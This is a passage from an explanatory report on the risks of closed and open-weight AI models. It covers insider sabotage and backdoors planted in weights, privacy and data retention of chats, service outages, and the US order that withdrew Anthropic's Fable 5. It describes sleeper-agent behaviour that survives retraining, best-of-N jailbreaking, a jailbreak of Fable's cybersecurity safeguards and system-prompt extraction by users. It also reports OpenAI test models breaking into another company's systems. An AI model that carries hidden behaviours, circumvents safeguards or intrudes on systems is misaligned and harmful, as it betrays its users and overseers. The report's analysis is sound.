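The court ruled that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable, and the majority said it owed the government more deference because the case concerned national security. The court did not find that Anthropic had secretly tampered with anything. The restrictions at issue were open, but *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court observed they had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. At the hearing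 in May, two of the judges also raised concerns that Claude was opaque. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that the same is true of other AI models.

A federal judge in California had already reached the opposite result on the other designation. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin set it aside after finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views.

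The two courts disagree less about security than it seems. Lin applied a law that defines supply chain risk more narrowly, and the D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under it. The courts do disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation, whereas the majority thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company had campaigned for AI regulation.

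On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, with the label still in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

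### Which controls would stop an insider?

The simplest safeguard against a lone saboteur is to require a second person's approval for every change. Suppose 100 employees can alter a model, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to sabotage it. There is about a 9.5% chance that at least one of them is willing, but only about a 0.5% chance that at least two are, and they would still have to find each other.

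If a provider requires two people to approve each change, the second may approve it without reading it. Some employees may also be able to skip the step, as someone at xAI did in May 2025. The rule therefore works best when the software installs a change only if two people have signed it. The rule does little against a chief executive who can give orders to both people.

Logs record who changed what and when. They need to be stored where the people being monitored cannot edit them, and somebody has to read them. A log of system prompt changes would quickly show what went wrong in a case like Grok's. A log of training runs is less revealing. It may name the engineer who started a run and the files it used, but not show that 250 of the documents were doctored. Logs also miss whatever happens off the network. Bot Mutiny reported that the Justice Department has charged an OpenAI engineer with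 a wiretapping offense, alleging that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment.

A provider can also publish a fingerprint of its weights, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if any of the weights do. Auditors who had tested a model could then check that the company was still running the same one, though the fingerprint would not show whether the original was trustworthy. Customers cannot easily check which version is running. Confidential computing could in principle prove this to them, but it is not yet ready for the largest models.

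That is a job for outside auditors, and the experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that they need the training data as well as access to the model. But every auditor is a potential insider. The Mythos group reportedly got in through a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models. A provider can reduce this danger by having auditors work on its own machines, under the same logging as its staff, though it then has some control over what they see.

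Publishing the system prompt is much easier. After the May incident, xAI promised to post Grok's prompts with a record of changes, tighten its review process, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to publish theirs. Outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, although users have sometimes tricked chatbots into revealing the real one. Publication would expose a clumsy edit like those at xAI, but it would not reveal anything an insider had trained into the weights.

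It is unclear how far companies are willing to go to stop insiders. In 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, which suggests that it didn't think it could promise to stop them. An engineer who knows how the company monitors its training runs, for example, could plant a hidden behavior in a model.

### What open weights would change

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer is safe from changes like those at xAI, because they write the system prompt themselves and the developer cannot alter their copy. They can also compare its fingerprint with other people's to check that nobody tampered with the download.

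Users who have their own copies of a model are not protected from anything an insider planted before release, because every copy would contain it. Having the weights would not make a hidden behavior obvious, since nobody can detect a loyalty by reading the numbers. The training data, which gave the successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment crucial evidence, is often unavailable too. Users can train the model further to try to remove a fault they have not found, but the sleeper agents kept their hidden behavior through that kind of training.

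Open weights make a long search easier. Anyone can test the model without asking permission, and it stays the same from one test to the next. If 300 groups each tried 10,000 different random conversations, they would reach the 3 million needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault. They would still have to recognize the fault as more than an ordinary mistake. Customers of a closed service could attempt the same search, but the provider might change the model halfway through or block accounts that behaved strangely. A dishonest provider could also give suspected testers a version without the fault.

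A closed provider can offer part of this stability by letting customers stay on a fixed version, but customers have to trust that the provider isn't changing it. Whoever holds the weights, a customer that stays on one version avoids later tampering but also misses later corrections, and it has to trust the developer's staff again whenever it upgrades.

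## Who can read what users send to a closed model?

The case against key escrow applies most directly to the conversations that an AI provider stores. The provider can usually read them and keeps many people's secrets together, so one break-in or court order can expose them all. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their analysis also covered systems that give direct access to readable text, such as a social network with a built-in way for police to get in. As a warning, they cited the US government's personnel office, which many federal agencies relied on. When intruders got past its weak security, those agencies lost sensitive data too.

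Unlike an escrow agent, a provider needs the user's text to do its job, but usually only for the seconds or minutes the model takes to answer. A provider that keeps the text longer does so for another reason, such as letting the user return to the chat, looking for misuse, training later models or obeying a court order. For conversations, the nearest equivalent to abolishing escrow is deleting the text as soon as the user has the answer.

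### What happens to a message

Suppose the woman with the hospital letter uploads her photograph of it to a chatbot and asks what the diagnosis means. Her phone encrypts the picture before sending it, so her mobile network cannot read it. The picture is decrypted when it reaches the service, sometimes on another company's machines. For example, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt some requests to its API, which lets customers' own programs use its models.

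The inference server then holds the picture and the question in readable form while the model processes them. Someone with enough control over the server could copy them from its memory. The server may also save some intermediate calculations so that it doesn't have to repeat them when she asks a follow-up question. OpenAI may keep these calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours, even for API customers whose contracts forbid retention. If the model uses an outside tool, the tool's operator receives whatever the model sends and applies its own retention rules.

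Next, the service saves the chat to her account, where anyone who gets in can read it. Software also checks the chat for misuse. Providers say they restrict which employees can look. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that, by default, no employee can read business conversations with its strongest models. It says a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when software has flagged it, and that a log they cannot alter records each access.

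When the woman deletes the chat, it disappears from her screen immediately, but the provider may keep its copy longer. If she saved the photograph to ChatGPT's file library, it stays there until she deletes it separately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* list the current retention periods for individual users. Both companies normally delete text from API customers within 30 days.

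| Type of chat | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in the user's history | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Flagged for misuse | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years |
| Stripped of the user's identity | May survive deletion | Up to 5 years if the user allows training |

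Retention periods determine how far back a thief could read, much as the age of an escrowed key does. If traffic is steady, five years of stored conversations is about 61 times as many as 30 days' worth. Removing names reduces the harm, but a letter that mentions a rare disease, a small town and the date of an operation may still identify the patient. Deleting a Claude chat keeps it out of future training but cannot remove it from a model that Anthropic has already trained.

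### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a US court stopped OpenAI from deleting most users' chats. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and had accused it of destroying evidence through automatic deletion. A magistrate judge told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to TechRound. VentureBeat reported that the company had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May.

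The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The judge exempted the Enterprise plan. The order also did not affect the education plan or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI did not store.

OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, so the order did not let the Times read anything at first. But it did make OpenAI store more chats. The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that keeping deleted chats for longer would create new risks of a breach, which is the same argument that critics make against key escrow.

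OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the judge signed on October 9. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Later in October, OpenAI said it was still storing users' data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it.

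The publishers eventually got access to some conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times asked for 1.4 billion chats in May 2025. OpenAI argued that a sample of 20 million was large enough, but it appealed on privacy grounds when the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over that many. It complied after the district judge ruled. Before handing over the chats, OpenAI put them through a process meant to remove or mask personal details, and it limited what the Times could copy or print. The magistrate judge had relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case.

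Few, if any, of the people who wrote those 20 million chats had anything to do with the lawsuit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the dispute by calling for an "AI privilege" similar to the confidentiality between a patient and a doctor. Such a privilege could keep conversations out of court, but it would not protect them from theft.

### How often do the police ask, and what has leaked?

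Police demands have been much narrower, but their number is growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 government demands for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the latest figure, 146 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many as eighteen months earlier. In those six months, OpenAI also received 620 demands for other data, such as names and email addresses, and 28 emergency requests.

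Governments don't always get the user data they demand. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025 lists 62 cases in which the company disclosed content, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same months lists two demands for content, covering eight accounts, and the company provided data for both. Reports on secret national security orders are less informative. Anthropic gives only a range of 0 to 99 for 2024.

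More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, so only a very small share of them have had a chat disclosed in this way. The company also has time to examine each demand, since it received fewer than one content demand a day in early 2026. The escrow plans of the 1990s, by contrast, required escrow agents to answer thousands of police agencies within an hour or two. This difference may not last long if demand keeps growing at its recent pace.

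US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to child protection authorities, about 870 for every police demand for user content it received. Lawyers can also request a user's data for a civil case. OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for doing so, and says it will notify the user first where it can.

Some users' chats have been exposed without a court order or a sophisticated attack. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and in some cases possibly the first message of a new chat. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats in readable form. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, but this didn't protect people who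 used the model through DeepSeek's own service, because open weights keep a conversation from the developer only if the model runs somewhere else.

### How users can keep text from the provider

If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody can order a provider to preserve the conversation or steal it from one, although malicious software on the computer could still read it. But the best open-weight models do not fit on ordinary machines. Even if it held nothing else, a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 16 billion weights at two bytes each, or 64 billion compressed to half a byte each. The woman with the hospital letter would have to accept a weaker answer. A hospital could buy suitable servers, or rent them and trust the cloud company not to read the conversations.

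A business can use a closed model under a zero-retention contract, in which the provider promises not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers these terms to API customers it approves, with exceptions. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, and some features store data even under zero retention. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also give a customer written notice, withdraw zero retention for particular models, and let staff read content that its software flags. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for business customers, points out that the promise covers what OpenAI's staff can see, while automated systems still process everything.

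A contract lets customers sue a provider that breaks it, but they cannot see whether the provider has complied. Confidential computing is meant to let them check. The idea is the same as for protecting weights, except that the secret belongs to the user and the hardware must hide it from the operator. The server's processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the fingerprint with a built-in key. The user's device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and only then sends a message that the protected part of the machine can decrypt.

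Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, applies this idea to requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple designed the servers, publishes the software they run, and records each version's fingerprint in a public log. An iPhone will encrypt a request only for servers that can prove they are running a version in the log. The servers have no remote login that Apple's engineers could use to inspect them, and their software erases each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder for a dishonest operator to steer one person's requests to a rigged server.

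Users still have to trust Apple a good deal, because it makes both the server that offers the proof and the phone that checks it. Someone outside the company also has to read the published software carefully enough to find a flaw or a hidden copying feature, and the chips must resist tampering by people with physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the key that certain Intel processors use to prove what they are running. Apple uses different chips, so the attack does not apply directly to its servers, but the operator of a data center always has physical access.

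Even so, Private Cloud Compute protects users better than a contract does, because Apple would have to tamper with hardware or publish incriminating software to read requests on a large scale. The largest models cannot yet run this way.

### Can a provider catch misuse without reading?

If a provider cannot read conversations, its staff cannot review them for misuse. Software can check each message and then discard it, but this misses attacks that are visible only across many messages. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of working, someone who tries 300 has about a 78% chance of at least one success.

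For this reason, in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers who wanted its most capable models to accept 30 days' data retention, even if they had zero-retention agreements. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. In August OpenAI announced a way to look for patterns without keeping the text itself, and in September Anthropic announced a similar plan. Eligible customers could have zero retention until Anthropic's new system was ready.

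OpenAI began introducing its system, Private Safety Processing, on September 22. As Convective describes it, the system selects some exchanges because software has found them suspicious and others as part of a sample. It encrypts each one and writes it to the customer's cloud storage, where the customer must leave it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records. If the customer has also added its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open them, much as Clipper's investigators needed both halves of a unit key. Automated checks look for patterns across the records. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that staff will see only an alert's category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

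The design makes OpenAI a less concentrated target, because a thief who copied everything the company stored would get an index and would have to steal from thousands of customers separately to read their conversations. But the checking software must still process text in readable form, so an intruder who took control of it might read records as they passed through. Customers also have to trust that OpenAI's software sends back only what the company says it does.

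Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also keeps the records in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee. But if the customer were a criminal group posing as a software company, the criminals would receive the warnings about themselves, so the arrangement depends on Anthropic choosing its customers carefully. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds the practical difficulty that customers have to find people to deal with the alerts.

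Providers may need many people to review flagged conversations, because even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100 million daily conversations involve serious misuse, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 950 correct alerts and 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. A provider that acted on every alert without reading the conversation would cut off many innocent people. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant text, so a wrongly accused user may have to give up some privacy to show they did nothing wrong.

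A provider could also run the checks inside protected hardware, so that customers could verify which software was examining their text and what it could send out. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because every change to a filter changes its fingerprint. If the provider revises the filter weekly to block new jailbreaks, someone outside the company has to examine a new version every week. Publishing the filter in full would make that easier but would also let attackers practice against their own copy.

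Automated checks face the same objection as proposals to scan pictures on users' phones, which is that whoever controls the software can search everyone for something new. A filter built to find plans for biological weapons could be changed to find plans for a labor strike, and an alert containing only a category and an account number would be enough to identify the strikers. Protected hardware would at most let outsiders notice that the filter had changed, and would not prevent the change.

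The objection is still weaker for AI services than for phones. A phone scanner inspects pictures that the owner may have meant to show only to family or friends, while a chatbot's user has chosen to send text to the provider's computers, which have to process it anyway. A check that runs there and keeps nothing adds little to what the provider could already see. But a chatbot filter is likely to make more mistakes than a phone scanner, because it has to classify text by what the user means, not just match known images.

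OpenAI and Anthropic designed their new systems for businesses, which had refused to use the strongest models without them. Individual users have had less bargaining power. When the woman asks ChatGPT or Claude about her hospital letter, the provider still has a copy it can read, which remains for up to 30 days after she deletes the conversation.

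## What happens when a provider fails or is ordered to stop?

People lose access to a closed model when the service breaks down, when a company in the supply chain decides to stop serving them, or when a government orders the model off the market. Breakdowns are by far the most common and usually last minutes or hours. Commercial cut-offs and government orders are rarer, but they can last for weeks or be permanent, and the provider's engineers can't fix them. Key escrow offers little guidance here because an escrow agent can shut down without interrupting anyone's messages.

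### How often do the services go down?

On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for much of the day. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating-system update that had disconnected many of the servers running its models from the network. At the worst point, about a third of ChatGPT requests failed.

On November 18, 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or X because of a failure at Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on one of its databases, which doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognize bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software across Cloudflare's network. Nothing was wrong with the models or the computers running them. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but Cloudflare needed nearly six to fully restore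 service.

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Claude's outage began at 13:26 UTC, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 3, 2026* (2026), and ended nearly three hours later, at 16:16, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes, and its status page recorded a second period of errors afterwards. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports that Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone.

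Two of these failures may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, one of its partners, rents a SpaceX data center called Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so a fault in a competitor's building may have taken down Claude. But CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause, and OpenAI's routing error seems to be a separate problem.

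ChatGPT has been fairly reliable over a whole year. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which detects outages from users' complaints, recorded 22 incidents in the twelve months to September 3, 2026, totaling 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime, or 99.74% uptime. The method seems to time outages well, since it put the start of the September outage within a minute of OpenAI's own figure. It is less good at measuring how many people an outage affected, and it can miss faults that few users report.

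OpenAI and Anthropic also publish uptime percentages on their status pages, but each company decides what counts as an outage. A fault that cuts off one user in ten may barely affect the published figure.

Twenty-two hours of downtime a year is a nuisance for someone drafting a letter, but it could be dangerous for a hospital that uses the model to sort emergency patients, particularly if the failures all come on busy weekday mornings.

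### When a supplier cuts off access

In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic had chosen not to supply a likely competitor, and no failure or order had forced it to act. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude by connecting their own Anthropic accounts.

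Anthropic itself could lose a supplier in much the same way. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, and Elon Musk has said that SpaceX may end the deal early if it gives enough notice and might need the capacity back if computing power became extremely scarce. Anthropic would also find the capacity hardest to replace during such a shortage.

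A contract can soften this kind of cut-off by guaranteeing notice, which gives the customer time to move to another supplier. It protects the customer much less against a cut-off ordered by a government.

### How the US government took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, but three days later nobody outside the company could use either. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, to help them find and fix software flaws.

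The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also said the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

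Officials were understandably worried. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, and only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable's users. A jailbreak that removed the safeguards would in effect have released Mythos to everyone. Amazon's technique was much more limited. It prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

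All the reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply rely on sources close to the company. Axios' source said that officials phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The deadline evidently passed without a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Customers therefore had almost no warning, though Anthropic may have had more than 90 minutes.

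In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without government approval, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

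Anthropic argued that the flaws Amazon's technique had uncovered were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. It wrote that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

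More than 100 cybersecurity experts wanted the order reversed, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, so she was not a randomly chosen judge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the government was using powers that were not designed for models accessed through an API.

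The government's defenders blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official said that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model was as capable as Mythos.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users the government had already approved, and officials suspected one of the new organizations of having ties to China. Some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish the company for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's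 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

Girnus also pointed out that export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s had generally failed. A closed model is much easier to control. People could copy encryption software, carry it abroad or write their own. Fable ran only on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so one letter to Anthropic was enough to remove it worldwide.

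### How Fable came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fable had been off for more than 18 days, nearly twenty times ChatGPT's total recorded outage time in a year.

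During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

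Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Lutnick lifted the ban because the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

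The withdrawal probably didn't keep much from attackers. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

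Because Anthropic controlled Fable, it could withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people in one evening and later repair the service for all of them by adding a new filter. It could not have done either with an open-weight model.

Anthropic could have made the repair without taking Fable offline, though, because a classifier is separate software and a new one can be added while people use the model. The shutdown only kept people from using the jailbreak until the repair was made. That would have mattered a great deal if the jailbreak had opened up everything Mythos could do, but according to Anthropic it opened up far less.

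The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to search their internal tools, sales systems and code for anything that still called the suspended models. Products that automatically adopted the newest model were especially exposed. Even switching to Opus 4.8 might require a company to check its promises to its own customers, its rules on handling data and any tests its industry required. Another law firm, Steptoe, concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model.

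### Why a second provider helps less than it seems

Suppose a hospital's software can use either of two AI services, and each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that both services run on the same company's cloud, which is down 0.1% of the time. The hospital then has no service when the cloud is down, or when the cloud is up but both services have failed on their own. The total is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000025, or about 0.1025% of the time, which is about nine hours a year.

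| Services the hospital can use | Yearly downtime if failures are independent | Yearly downtime with a shared cloud |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8 hours | 52.5 hours |
| Two | 13 minutes | 9.0 hours |
| Three | 4 seconds | 8.8 hours |

A second provider is still worth having, since it cuts the hospital's downtime by more than 40 hours. But the remaining nine hours are almost entirely due to outages of the shared cloud, so a third provider on the same cloud would cut only another 13 minutes. To reduce downtime much further, the hospital needs a service that doesn't depend on that cloud.

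The same reasoning makes the failures of September 3 look suspicious. If ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each had 22 outages a year lasting about an hour, and the outages were independent, all three would be down at once about every 2,300 years. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If each service failed ten times as often, all three would be down at once about every two years.

Heavy demand can also make all three services fail at once. They may all be busiest on American weekday mornings, and when one fails, its users may rush to the others and overload them. If a hospital plans to switch to Claude whenever ChatGPT fails, many other organizations probably have the same plan.

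Customers often cannot see whether their suppliers depend on the same company. A company that used Grok as its backup for Claude might not have known that Anthropic rented computers from Grok's owner. Buying the same model through several clouds helps if one cloud breaks down, but not if the model is withdrawn. The June order took Fable off Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as Anthropic's own.

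Two providers can also be subject to the same government. A US administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. A European hospital that uses both Claude and ChatGPT is protected if one of them fails, but not if the US government restricts both. A supplier from another country would reduce that risk, though the hospital would then have to trust a different government.

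### Can an open-weight model serve as a backup?

A copy of the model on the hospital's own machines avoids most of these shared causes of failure, including cloud outages and withdrawals. Some defenders have turned to local copies for another reason. Hugging Face, for example, used one when closed models refused to help it analyze an attack.

The hardware the hospital needs depends on how good the answers must be. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs a server with several of the largest chips. Such a server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If it costs $400,000, lasts four years and runs only during 50 hours of outages a year, the hospital pays $2,000 for each hour of use, before electricity and staff.

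Few hospitals would pay that for an idle machine. They could use it every day for routine or confidential work and keep the closed model for harder questions. Daily use would also show them whether the backup works. Renting a server only when needed would be cheaper, but in a cloud outage many other customers would be trying to rent one at the same time.

The hospital may not lose much ability by switching to an open-weight backup. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests. A model small enough for a modest server may be much further behind, but the difference may hardly matter for summarizing patients' records. A bigger problem is that instructions written for one model can work badly with another, so the hospital has to test its software on the backup before an emergency.

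The hospital also takes over the security work that a provider does for its customers. Its staff have to update the software that runs the model, control who can send it requests, watch for misuse and replace the model if somebody finds a dangerous fault. Many people who run their own models neglect basic security. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco reported finding more than 1,100 servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models, exposed to the public internet. About a fifth were ready to answer strangers' requests. A hospital that left its backup exposed like this might avoid an outage but suffer a break-in.

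### What financial regulators have said

Banks share many suppliers, and the effects of a failure that stopped all the banks at once could spread well beyond their customers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could make a disruption systemic, especially if firms couldn't switch quickly to an alternative. One of its examples was an outage of a widely used model that left many firms unable to make urgent payments.

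In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, examined the supply chain behind generative AI, including chips, cloud computing and models. It raised similar concerns about dependence on a few companies and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the problem and lacked good data. A regulator who doesn't know which banks' AI tools run on the same cloud cannot tell whether those banks' backups are independent.

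European supervisors can already oversee some of these suppliers directly, under a law on the financial sector's digital resilience. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has a similar power. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet used this power, and urged it to designate critical AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

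Oversight of this kind can make a supplier test its backups and disclose whom it depends on. It would not have kept Fable running in June, when Anthropic's computers were working normally and the company switched the model off to comply with an order.

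## How well does central control let providers detect misuse and fix faults?

A provider can usually act within days of learning about a fault or a criminal user, and a correction reaches everyone who uses the model. Noticing the problem is harder. An Iranian influence campaign had been placing articles in the press for more than a year when OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind it. In July 2026, another company had begun containing a break-in by OpenAI's test models before OpenAI traced the attack to itself.

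### From a suspicious request to a withdrawn model

If someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a hospital's network, the provider can tie the requests to an account with an email address, a payment card and an internet connection. Software also screens each request and answer. Claude Fable 5's classifiers do this for hacking, and Anthropic has published a list of the harms they are and are not designed to prevent.

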